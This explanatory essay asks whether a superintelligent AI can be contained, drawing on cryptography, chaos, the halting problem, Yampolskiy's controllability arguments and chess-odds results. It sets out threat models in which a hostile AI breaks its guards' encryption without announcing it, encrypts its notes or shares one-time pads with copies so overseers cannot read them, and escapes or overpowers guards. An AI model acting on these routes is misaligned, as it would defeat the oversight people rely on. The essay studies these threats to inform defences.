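Few people use one-time pads, because somebody has to deliver a pad as long as all the messages it will protect combined. Ordinary encryption uses short keys instead. Nearly every wrong key turns a long message into gibberish, so an attacker who tries the right one can recognise it, and only the work needed to find that key protects the message.

In a public-key system, anyone can lock a message with a published key, but only the holder of a private key can unlock it. Chen (2026) explains in *Securing the future* that the most widely used public-key systems, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, rely on the difficulty of two mathematical problems. For RSA, the problem is factoring large numbers. These commonly have 617 digits, and nobody has published a way for an ordinary computer to factor them in a practical amount of time.

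Nobody has proved that there is no fast method for factoring large numbers. A proof would settle whether P equals NP, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, which asks roughly whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Factoring seems hard because many able people have looked for a fast method and failed. Their failure is good evidence about what people can do, but weaker evidence about what a machine far better at mathematics could do.

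The difficulty also depends on the kind of computer. The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly. Engineers have not yet built one large enough, but R Street, a Washington think tank, reports that some projections of the number of qubits (the quantum version of bits) needed to break RSA have fallen from millions to fewer than 100,000.

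### The energy cost of guessing a key

Attackers who know no shortcut can still try every key, but this requires a minimum amount of energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat whenever it erases a bit of information, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, a little above room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

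A conventional computer that steps through a list of keys has to overwrite at least one bit for each key. The least energy the search could use is therefore the number of keys times Landauer's minimum. The last column of the table gives the number of steps for a quantum computer.

| Key length | Number of keys | Minimum energy at 300 K | Steps in a quantum search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^18 joules | about 10^19 |
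| 256 bits | 1.2 × 10^77 | about 3 × 10^56 joules | about 3 × 10^38 |

A large state could supply the 10^18 joules given for 128 bits, which the world's power stations generate in about three days. Real searches would need far more energy, because testing a key takes many operations and today's chips use much more than the minimum energy for each one. If each test erased 10,000 bits, even a perfectly efficient machine would need about sixteen years of the world's current energy use.

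For 256 bits, the energy required is about 3 × 10^56 joules. The Sun would need more than 10^22 years to put out that much, and converting all of its mass into energy would supply about one two-billionth of it. Cooling the computer to the temperature of deep space, about 3 K, would reduce the energy required only a hundredfold.

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, however, and a computer doesn't have to erase anything. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can run reversibly, by keeping enough information at every step to run it backwards. A reversible machine can in principle use arbitrarily little energy per step if it runs slowly enough. The energy argument therefore doesn't rule out every possible machine, but the number of steps is still a problem. A billion reversible computers, each testing 10^18 keys a second, would need about 10,800 years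 to try every 128-bit key and about 4 × 10^42 years to try every 256-bit key.

A quantum computer can search *N* possibilities in roughly √*N* steps, using a method that the computer scientist Lov Grover published in 1996. This effectively halves the length of the key. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum method can do much better when the problem has no structure to exploit. A million quantum computers sharing the search would finish only a thousand times sooner than one would. Defenders can cancel Grover's advantage by doubling the length of the key.

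All these figures are for blind guessing. A cipher (a method of encryption) might contain a flaw that lets an attacker skip most of the keys, and nobody has proved that the ciphers in everyday use are free of such flaws. Blind guessing would take 3 × 10^56 joules, but a superintelligence would presumably look for a method that takes less energy.

### Prediction and control

An AI that could predict its guards' every move might not need to break their codes. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, argue that chaos limits such forecasts however intelligent the forecaster is. A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its present state grow exponentially. Suppose the initial error is δ, and errors grow at a rate λ, so that after time *t* the error is δ*e*^(λ*t*). If the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, it lasts for a time

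*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Forecast length grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so even much better measurement extends a forecast very little. Measuring the starting state a million times more precisely adds ln(1,000,000)/λ, or about 14/λ, to the forecast. If errors double every day, λ is about 0.69 per day and the improvement adds 20 days. A second millionfold improvement adds another 20 days. In the real atmosphere, small disturbances grow faster than large ones, so the gain would probably be smaller. Heninger and Johnson note that after about ten days, detailed weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate.

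Measurements also cannot become more precise without limit, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from measuring a particle's exact position and motion together. If each bounce of a pinball multiplies an error in its position by five, an error the width of an atom grows to a centimetre in about twelve bounces.

This limit still allows many useful predictions. Nobody can forecast London's weather for each day of next July, but we can expect the month to be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could be better than people at finding such patterns. They suggest that chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour impossible to predict, which would make precise, long-term control of a person harder. Single neurons can behave chaotically, but it is not yet known whether whole brains do so to any great extent.

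Readers of the essay objected that intelligent agents don't have to predict everything in advance. A good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it and corrects its path again and again. If an agent can measure a system to within a millimetre and adjust it before the error grows tenfold, it can keep the system within a centimetre of its target indefinitely, even though it can't forecast the path more than a few moments ahead. Chaos may even help such an agent, because a tiny push at the right time has large effects later.

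The agent does need to stay in contact with a chaotic system to control it. Control engineers have proved, for simple unstable systems, that if errors double every day, a controller needs at least one bit of information a day to keep them within bounds. The sealed machine that answers one yes-or-no question a week could not send corrections that fast. One reader pointed out that an agent loses control of a chaotic system if it loses its connection to it, and another that other agents with quicker feedback could cancel its influence. Chaos is therefore a real obstacle for an agent that people have cut off, but only a small one if the agent can keep intervening. It is also less of an obstacle to destruction than to control, because an agent can wreck something without predicting the details of the outcome.

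### The cryptography findings of 2026

AI systems put several conjectured limits to the test in the second half of 2026. In July, Anthropic described an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, that one of its researchers had developed with the Claude Mythos Preview model. The attack halved the scheme's effective key size. For a scheme as strong as a 128-bit key, that would reduce the work of breaking it by a factor of 2^64, or about 18 billion billion. HAWK was only a candidate for standardisation, and it has since dropped out of consideration, according to Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*

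In October, models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had used since 1999 to argue that many problems have no fast solution. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. Under the hypothesis, the time any method needs grows at least as fast as 2^(ε*n*), for some fixed ε greater than zero. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the new algorithms' running time as 2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)). This refutes the hypothesis because the exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*.

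The difference is slight. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the constant hidden by the O notation, the factor that multiplies *n* is still about 0.97 for a million variables. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, a number more than 1,800 digits long. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), the MIT computer scientist Ryan Williams asked OpenAI whether any encryption was affected, and the company was reasonably sure that none was. Brunner and colleagues also show that a weaker conjecture from 1990 can replace the old one for most purposes. The weaker conjecture is that no method solves 3-SAT in 2^(*n*^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero, and the new algorithms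 don't contradict it.

On 30 November Anthropic published a result that came closer to encryption in use. It concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Lattice encryption hides a message by moving a point slightly off the grid, and an attacker without the key has to work out which grid point it came from. Two standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on this difficulty. ML-KEM sets up encryption keys, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures (Anews, *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption*, 2026). Both use structured lattices, whose points follow a repeating algebraic pattern. The pattern makes the systems more efficient but also gives attackers something to exploit.

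Unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm that exploits it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, assessed the work the day it was published. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm's running time is roughly *n*^(poly(*k*) log *n*), where *n* is the size of each structured component, *k* is the number of components and poly(*k*) is a polynomial in *k*. For a fixed *k*, this grows far more slowly than an exponential as *n* increases.

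But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and increase *k* for more security, so they don't grow in the direction that favours the attack. The formula also hides very large factors. If those factors and the polynomial all equalled 1, an *n* of 256 would give 256^8, or 2^64, operations, which would be alarming. CIRG estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of either standard. 2^1000 is the 302-digit figure in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026). NIST intended the smallest version of ML-KEM to be about as hard to break as a 128-bit key, so the new attack needs vastly more operations than the older ones, which are themselves far from feasible.

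Anthropic said it had tried and failed to extend the method into a practical threat. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), it called the two standards among the strongest public-key algorithms available but added that the results lower its "long-term confidence in structured lattices". Its other three papers made it more confident in unstructured lattices, which lack the repeating pattern. NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it had assessed the results and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also saw no threat, according to Woollacott's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (2026).

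On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US cybersecurity agencies added to the confusion by stating that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". They didn't name the cryptography. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, found it unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's papers, and noted that the NSA's accompanying guidance doesn't describe any algorithm as broken. Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that they had no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption. The statement could refer to an unpublished discovery, but nobody has publicly demonstrated a break of a deployed system, and rumours that RSA had been broken turned out to be false.

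These findings give some support to both sides of the argument about containment. Months of work by very capable AI did not break the deployed standards, and some of it strengthened the case for alternatives. But a conjecture that computer scientists had relied on for 27 years was refuted in October, and confidence in another weakened in November. *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein's cr.yp.to blog, quotes someone who defended ML-KEM in June on the grounds that no known attack exploited its structure to beat general methods at the sizes in use. That is still literally true, but five months later an attack does exploit the structure at larger sizes, and CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect improvements soon.

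The companies also chose to publish, whereas a hostile superintelligence that found a better attack would have no reason to announce it, so its guards might keep relying on broken encryption. CIRG recommends hybrid systems that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that an attacker has to break all of them. Otto reports that NIST has already picked a backup, HQC, that uses different mathematics. If two schemes each had an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. The real chance would probably be higher, because a superintelligence able to break one would be more likely to break the other.

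Encryption can also fail after the data has been stolen. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes a release in which the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. The worry for containment is that a thief can copy a dangerous model's encrypted file, keep it for years, and run the model once somebody breaks the cipher, even if the model's makers have since switched to a better one. A one-time pad would protect the file permanently, but somebody would have to guard a pad as large as the model.

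### From a limit to a safeguard

A limit on what an AI can do protects people only if every harmful plan requires exceeding it. AIvan can't decrypt a message encrypted with a one-time pad, but it may be able to read the message on Bob's screen after he decrypts it, cut the cable so that the message never arrives, or pursue its goal without the message. The theorem about the pad rules out only the decryption, so defenders have to find and block all the other routes, including those that people haven't thought of.

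A machine could also become dangerous far below the limits of physics. At Landauer's limit and 300 K, a computer running on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses, could erase 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Rough estimates put the brain at around 10^15 operations a second. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, the computer could do the work of about 7,000 brains on the power of one. The physical law that makes a 256-bit search hopeless therefore still allows superintelligence. A hostile machine wouldn't need to approach any limit of computation to start a war or an epidemic, since people have started both without doing so.

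These limits also apply to the people guarding an AI. An AI could encrypt its notes so that its overseers couldn't read them, and two copies that shared a one-time pad could exchange messages that no investigator could decipher. Chaos can make a complicated AI hard for people to predict, just as it may make people hard for the AI to predict. Some questions about what a program will do are also undecidable, meaning no single algorithm answers them correctly for every input. Guards who rely on secrecy or unpredictability therefore have to keep the AI from using them too, for example by recording everything it writes and refusing to pass on anything they can't read.

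A defence built on these limits also has to be in place early. In another RAND report, Vermeer considered how people might fight a rogue AI that had already spread around the world, and concluded that existing technical tools were "unlikely to offer reliable or effective solutions". Some measures might slow the AI's spread, but they would severely disrupt essential services, and the internet's redundancy would probably keep them from working fully. Specialised AI to hunt the rogue system could create new dangers, including another loss of control. Similarly, Alice and Bob must exchange their pad before AIvan is in a position to copy it.

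## Does computability theory prove that containment is impossible?

Mathematics also limits what people can find out about an AI before they let it act. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used a theorem from the 1930s to argue that containment is impossible in principle. They published a revised version in a journal under the same title in 2021. Their proof is correct, but it uses a much stricter definition of containment than most people would expect from the title.

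### The halting problem

Some programs eventually stop, such as one that counts to ten, and others run forever, such as one that counts up from 1 until it reaches a negative number. The halting problem is to find an algorithm that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Running the program isn't enough, because a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day.

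The British mathematician Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such algorithm exists. In modern terms, he supposed that one did exist, called H, and used it to build a program that H gets wrong.

1. A program is a piece of text, so a program can take another program's text, or its own, as input.
2. Write a program C that takes the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P would stop when run on its own text.
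3. If H answers that P would stop, C goes into an endless loop. If H answers that P would run for ever, C stops.
4. Now run C on its own text. If H answers that C will stop, C loops for ever. If H answers that C will run for ever, C stops.

H is wrong in both cases. Everything in C apart from H is easy to write, so H can't exist. A programmer could patch H to give the right answer about C, but somebody could then use the patched version to build a new C that it gets wrong.

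A superintelligence couldn't solve the halting problem either. Turing's proof is about Turing machines, which are simple idealised computers with unlimited memory. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that, according to current physics, no physical device can compute anything that a Turing machine can't. Quantum computers do some calculations much faster, but they don't make any new ones possible.

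### A program that does harm only if it halts

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as a program *R* that takes the state of the world as input *D* and acts on the world according to its output. They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm to humans "and allows it otherwise". The strategy therefore needs a checker, Harm(*R*, *D*), that always finishes and correctly determines whether running *R* on *D* would harm anyone.

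The argument that this checker can't exist uses a program called HaltHarm. It takes any program *T* and input *I*, runs *T* on *I*, and then carries out an instruction that harms people. Running *T* harms nobody, because it is only a calculation cut off from the world. HaltHarm therefore harms people if *T* halts, but never reaches the harmful instruction if *T* runs forever.

For example, Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose *T* tries these even numbers in order and stops if it finds an exception. HaltHarm would then hurt people only if the conjecture were false, so a perfect harm-checker would have to settle the conjecture. The checker would also have to determine, for any other choice of *T*, whether *T* ever stops, which would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so no perfect harm-checker exists.

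To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program and that at least one of its instructions harms humans. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every case of the containment problem.

This means every checker that always finishes will misjudge at least one program. It doesn't mean that a harmful program will get through, because the checker might err only by refusing harmless programs. It also doesn't identify any particular AI that people can't judge.

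The journal version is more careful than the preprint. According to its abstract, only "total containment" is impossible, and people might use approximate methods with "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". But Iyad Rahwan, one of its authors, went further in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, saying that the result in effect "makes the containment algorithm unusable". This is true only if the algorithm has to be right in every case.

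### Recognising a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that people may not know when a superintelligent machine has arrived. They base this on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, which they say covers any property that some Turing machines have and others lack. Fox points out that their version of the theorem is too broad. For example, a Turing machine has a fixed number of internal states, and anyone can check whether it has exactly twelve by counting them.

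Rice's theorem applies to properties of what a program does, meaning which output it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. For instance, no algorithm can always determine whether two programs do the same thing. But the theorem doesn't cover how a program works, including its speed and memory use.

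Fox conjectures that intelligence depends partly on speed, since few people would have been impressed by ChatGPT if each reply had taken a year. If so, Rice's theorem would not apply, and he calls the result about recognising superintelligence flawed.

A small change to the halting argument answers his objection about speed, so superintelligence is still no easier to recognise. Suppose we add a step to the start of a fast, intelligent program. Given a question *n* letters long, the new program first runs some other program *T* for *n* steps. If *T* has stopped by then, the new program prints nonsense. Otherwise, it answers as before. If *T* never stops, the new program is as intelligent as the old one and barely slower. If *T* stops after a thousand steps, the new program answers every question of a thousand letters or more with nonsense. An algorithm that could always tell which of these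 programs were intelligent would therefore solve the halting problem.

The argument works only if the definition of intelligence covers questions of unlimited length. People who want to know whether a system is superintelligent would more likely give it a few thousand hard problems and a time limit. They can find out whether it passes by running the test. As with any exam, they might still be wrong about how it would do on other problems.

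Fox makes a similar objection to the main result. He defines a contained machine as one that doesn't reveal dangerous information in its output or leak it while computing, for example by briefly writing a secret in memory where an observer could read it. Whether a machine leaks depends on how it works, so Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether people can always recognise a contained machine. He accepts that Alfonseca and colleagues are right if containment concerns outputs alone. This is a fair correction to the proof, but it means guards must check for leaks during computation as well as for dangerous output.

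### Judging one program instead of all of them

Guards need to judge only the machine they are guarding, not every possible program. This is the main reply in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable.

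Any yes-or-no question about a single program is decidable in the technical sense. One algorithm always answers yes and another always answers no, so one of them is right, even if nobody knows which. Undecidability applies only to infinite collections of questions. For a single AI, the practical question is whether anyone can find a proof that it is safe.

Alfonseca and colleagues give an example of how hard that can be. A "busy beaver" is a Turing machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, among machines with the same number of states. No algorithm can identify the busy beavers for every number of states. When they wrote, even the five-state case was open, because about 40 machines seemed to run forever but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled that case with a software-checked proof covering all of the roughly 17 trillion five-state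 machines. People can therefore solve some cases of an undecidable problem, but this one took decades even though a five-state program is tiny.

Guards may also be able to choose which program they judge. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, suggest starting with a few components already proved safe and combining them only in ways that preserve the proof. Builders could make infinitely many systems this way without having to check an arbitrary program. CSER adds that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs as part of its work, which would remove an assumption behind Alfonseca and colleagues' argument. It points out that a person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people choose what to do for reasons, and nobody calls them unpredictable in principle.

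Today's AI doesn't fit this picture very well. Developers train large neural networks instead of assembling them from proven components, and they routinely let AI agents write and run new programs. Fox quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thought that if a superintelligence arrived as a black box, as if from outer space, people's chances of controlling it would be "roughly zero". Russell argued that people build the machine themselves and so don't have to accept a black box. Fox worries that they are building black boxes anyway. CSER also concedes that complex programs may be very hard to predict in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

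### A checker that refuses when in doubt

A checker can avoid approving anything harmful by refusing every program it can't prove safe. Suppose an AI writes programs for a hospital pump, and more than 10 units of a drug in a day would harm the patient. The checker adds up every dose in the program, even if the dose depends on a condition, and multiplies each repeated dose by the stated maximum number of repeats. It refuses any program containing a repeated step with no stated maximum, and accepts the others only if the total is 10 units or less.

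| Program for one day | Most it could really give | Checker's total | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give 2 units, four times | 8 | 8 | Accept |
| Give 3 units, five times | 15 | 15 | Refuse |
| If the patient has a fever, give 6 units; if not, give 5 | 6 | 11 | Refuse |
| Search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture; if one turns up, give 50 units | 0 if the conjecture is true | No maximum | Refuse |

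The checker reads each program once, so it always finishes. Its total is never lower than the amount the pump really gives, because it counts each dose at least as many times as the pump could give it. Every program it accepts is therefore safe. Its only mistake is to refuse some safe programs, such as the one for fever.

A better checker would detect that a patient can't both have a fever and not have one, and would accept the third program. But however much programmers improve it, it will still reject infinitely many safe programs. If it wrongly rejected only a finite number, they could add a list of those exceptions and obtain the perfect checker that Alfonseca and colleagues proved impossible.

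A checker that approves only what it can prove safe also withstands the trick in Turing's proof. Melo and colleagues describe a program that contains a copy of its checker, uses the copy to check itself, and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. It does harm if approved and behaves well if refused. The cautious checker will refuse this program, which prevents the harm and loses the guards only a useless program.

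Programmers already use checkers like this. The Linux operating system lets users load small programs into its core, but only after a verifier has confirmed that the programs will finish and won't access memory they shouldn't. Users complain that the verifier rejects safe programs, which they then have to rewrite until they pass. Security researchers have also found bugs in the verifier that let harmful programs through, so the guarantee depends on the verifier being correct.

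Computer scientists call this approach formal verification. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that it works for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but think it is useless for a superintelligence that takes in the state of the world and works on epidemics or poverty. A strict checker would certainly refuse all large neural networks today, including any that were safe, because nobody knows how to prove from a network's billions of numbers that it will never produce a harmful plan.

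Guards who refuse every program they can't prove safe may refuse many safe ones. They could refuse far fewer if the AI wrote the programs and had to supply a proof of safety with each one, which software would check. A more capable AI would be better at finding such proofs, so the guards would have to refuse less of its work. But they would still have to define "safe" correctly. If the checker for a drug pump tested only whether the dose stayed under 10 units, it could approve a program that killed a patient who was taking another drug.

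None of this counts as containment under Alfonseca and colleagues' definition, which requires allowing everything harmless, because a cautious checker blocks some harmless things too. Their argument depends mostly on that requirement. People usually consider a dangerous animal contained even if its cage also prevents it from doing some harmless things.

### Finite memory and time

The proof also relies on the unlimited memory of Turing machines. A real computer with *M* bits of memory can be in at most 2^*M* different states. If it receives no new input and makes no random choices, it must either halt or repeat a state within 2^*M* steps, and if it repeats a state, it loops forever. Anyone who watches for that long will know whether it halts, so the question is decidable.

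To check a machine with 80 bits of memory, a checker that could examine 10^18 steps a second would need about two weeks. For 300 bits, less than the memory needed to store forty letters, it would need more than 10^64 years. Melo and colleagues therefore call checking every possible case "decidable, though untractable". The main obstacle is time rather than memory, since the checker needs only about twice the machine's memory, enough for a copy of the machine and a counter. Melo and colleagues incorrectly claim that checking a computer would take a much bigger computer, which would need a bigger one still to check it.

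A time limit helps more than a memory limit. Melo and colleagues observe that a language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each word, but may no longer be guaranteed to stop when someone runs it in a loop as an agent. A counter that ends the loop after a set number of steps restores that guarantee. People can then find out what the agent would do with a given input by running a sealed copy for that many steps.

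This rehearsal shows the agent's output but not its effects on the world. If the agent sends an email and waits for a reply, somebody has to guess the reply and give it to the sealed copy. Even an algorithm that solved the halting problem would need an accurate model of people to predict that reply.

### Containment without prediction

Physical isolation avoids the need to predict what the program will do. If a machine has no route to the outside world, its harmful instruction does nothing, so the answer to "will this harm anyone outside?" is always no. Alfonseca and colleagues use the same idea in their proof when they treat *T* as harmless because it is cut off from the world. They also discuss sealing a superintelligence in a Faraday cage. Their only objection is that people would lose the superintelligence's benefits.

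Guards can get some of those benefits by checking a program's output instead of the program itself. The hospital could fit its pump with a valve that closes after 10 units. It could then run any program, including the search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, without risking an overdose or having to work out whether the search will ever stop.

Melo and colleagues propose a similar filter for AI. A judging program examines each output, and the filter replaces anything the judge rejects with a harmless answer chosen in advance. The system takes longer to run and gives some useless answers, but the judge has approved everything that leaves it. They say the main difficulty is defining the judge, since most useful answers are much harder to check than a dose.

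Isolation and filters can still fail because of engineering flaws or because somebody bypasses them, but the halting problem doesn't make these failures inevitable.

### Yampolskiy's wider case

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues more broadly that nobody could fully control advanced AI. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he complains that researchers work on controlling superintelligence without having shown that control is possible. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

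Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without being asked, because it has judged that exercise would be good for them. From the first kind to the last, the car becomes less likely to follow a foolish order but also less subject to the passenger's decisions. Yampolskiy concludes that humanity can be "either protected or respected, but not both".

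Yampolskiy supports this with a paradox. If someone orders an explicitly controlled AI to "Disobey!", it violates the order whether it obeys or not. This shows that no machine can follow every possible order, which is equally true of a soldier or a dog, but it doesn't prevent anyone from switching the machine off. The trade-off between safety and control is more serious, but Yampolskiy claims only that nobody can have both with 100% certainty. A car on a fenced track can't reach the motorway under any of the four kinds of control.

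Yampolskiy also draws on control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other changing systems. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved that the simplest fully successful regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Yampolskiy argues that people can't model a superintelligence and so can't regulate it. But a regulator only has to model the part of the system it regulates. For example, a cage can keep a tiger away from visitors without a model of the tiger's thoughts.

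His more practical arguments are harder to answer. He quotes a claim that even an AI proven safe wouldn't solve the problem worldwide, because someone could strip out its safeguards and distribute the altered program, or develop a dangerous one independently. He adds that malicious people could misuse an AI they controlled. Both points depend on who can obtain the programs and the hardware to run them, not on a theorem about computation.

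Haider has also argued that people can't contain advanced AI, citing the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem among other limits. Haider defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. Containment again needs much less than that, since guards may be able to limit what a machine affects even if they can't predict it.

Yampolskiy's paper includes several opposing views. Yudkowsky, who is very pessimistic, objects that calling friendly AI theoretically impossible is a claim about every possible design, so one working design would refute it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence that it is unsolvable. Yampolskiy replies that the optimists offer opinions instead of proofs. He is right, but the lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't show that it is impossible.

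He also accepts that people could trade some of an AI's capability for more control, and that the resulting system could be very beneficial with only limited risk. His case is therefore much weaker for a superintelligence whose abilities people have capped than for one that keeps improving itself.

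## Can people hold a stronger mind in check from a better position?

People might be able to contain a machine more intelligent than themselves if they start from a strong enough position. They would control the building, the power supply and the computers, and could have hundreds of guards. Chess offers a way to measure how much such a head start helps. Computers have played better than any human for about two decades, and removing some of the computer's pieces at the start gives the human an advantage of known size.

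### A head start in chess

Elo ratings predict the results of chess games from players' past results. If your opponent's rating is *d* points above yours, your expected score per game is

*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Two players with the same rating each expect 50%. A player 400 points behind expects 1/11, or about 9%, and a player 800 points behind expects 1/101, or about 1%.

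The developers of Leela Chess Zero, a free chess engine (a program that plays chess), have built versions that play "at odds", meaning that they start without some of their pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that in 31 games against humans without one of its rooks, the engine won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Each human had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while the engine moved at blitz speed, at which a game lasts only a few minutes. The tournament tested chess players' decades-old belief that a master with an extra rook would beat anyone in a slow game.

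In early 2026 the engine played with a larger handicap, giving up its queen for one of the human's knights. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the engine on his home computers, offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), several grandmasters tried and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, succeeded.

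The table also includes matches by two other grandmasters, Awonder Liang and Hikaru Nakamura. Liang's are from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), and Nakamura's are from a forum post by Kaufman, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

| Human side | Engine starts without | Speed | Score (human–engine) | Human share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liang | A knight | Mostly blitz | 4.5–9.5 | 32% |
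| Nakamura | A knight | Blitz | 2–14 | 13% |
| Nakamura | A rook | Blitz | 4.5–9.5 | 32% |
| Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | A rook | Mostly blitz | 14.5–44.5 | 25% |
| Jerusalem players, rated 1900 to 2463 | A rook | Slow | 9–22 | 29% |
| Xiong | Its queen (Xiong starts without a knight) | Blitz | 20–14 | 59% |

Kaufman wrote most of these reports about an engine he runs himself, though anyone can replay the Jerusalem games online.

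A head start clearly makes up for a large difference in strength. From the Jerusalem results, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a player rated about 2400 would score 50% against the engine at rook odds in slow games. Suppose the engine would be rated 3400 with all its pieces, an invented round number. In a game with equal pieces, the 2400 player would expect to score about 0.3%, so the extra rook would make up for a gap of 1,000 points.

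Time to think also matters. The top-50 grandmasters had an average rating of 2714 and scored 25% at rook odds. By the Elo formula, this gives the engine a rating of 2909 at those odds, about 195 points above theirs. The same calculation for the slow games in Jerusalem gives the engine a rating of 2321, so the extra time was worth almost 600 points to the humans. Liang's results fit this pattern, since he lost six of his ten fastest games and none of his four slower ones.

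But people find it hard to judge in advance how large a lead they need. Nakamura expected the extra rook to help him much more than the extra knight had, and the result surprised him. The engine also became far stronger at knight odds once its developers gave it a neural network trained to play from behind. A lead that is big enough against an unprepared opponent may be too small against one that has practised with a disadvantage.

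The humans also had to play almost perfectly. Nobody in Jerusalem won at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by another engine, and some players lost with 92%. The engine kept the position complicated and won material back a little at a time, until one serious mistake made the game close. Guards could similarly lose their advantage through a series of small concessions that each seem harmless.

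Guards have an easier task than chess players in one respect, because they only need a draw. Liang avoided defeat in 57% of his games, but guards have to avoid it every time, so even a much better record than his would not be enough. In experiments where weaker overseers supervise stronger AI systems, oversight generally fails more often as the gap in ability grows.

### Why chess flatters the human side

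Chess has fixed rules and both players see the whole board, so a grandmaster who loses to an engine could have considered every move that beat them. A superintelligence might attack through a software flaw that nobody else has discovered, or prepare for months before its guards realise that a contest has begun. Unlike a chess engine, it might also talk to its guards.

People know roughly how much a rook is worth in chess because they have played the game for centuries, but nobody has comparable experience of how much a locked door or a second guard would help against a superintelligence.

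Chess leaves out some human advantages too. Nakamura couldn't unplug the engine, ask a hundred colleagues for advice or use a second engine to check his moves. People guarding an AI could do all of these things, and their advantage could be much larger than an extra queen. A player with a king and queen against a lone king can force checkmate within ten moves, however intelligent the opponent is. Intelligence stops helping once the position is simple enough and the other side knows the method. A sealed machine that can only light one of two lamps is in roughly the same position as the lone king. An AI agent with internet access can take far more actions, and its guards can't see most of the environment it acts in.

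### Intelligence and power

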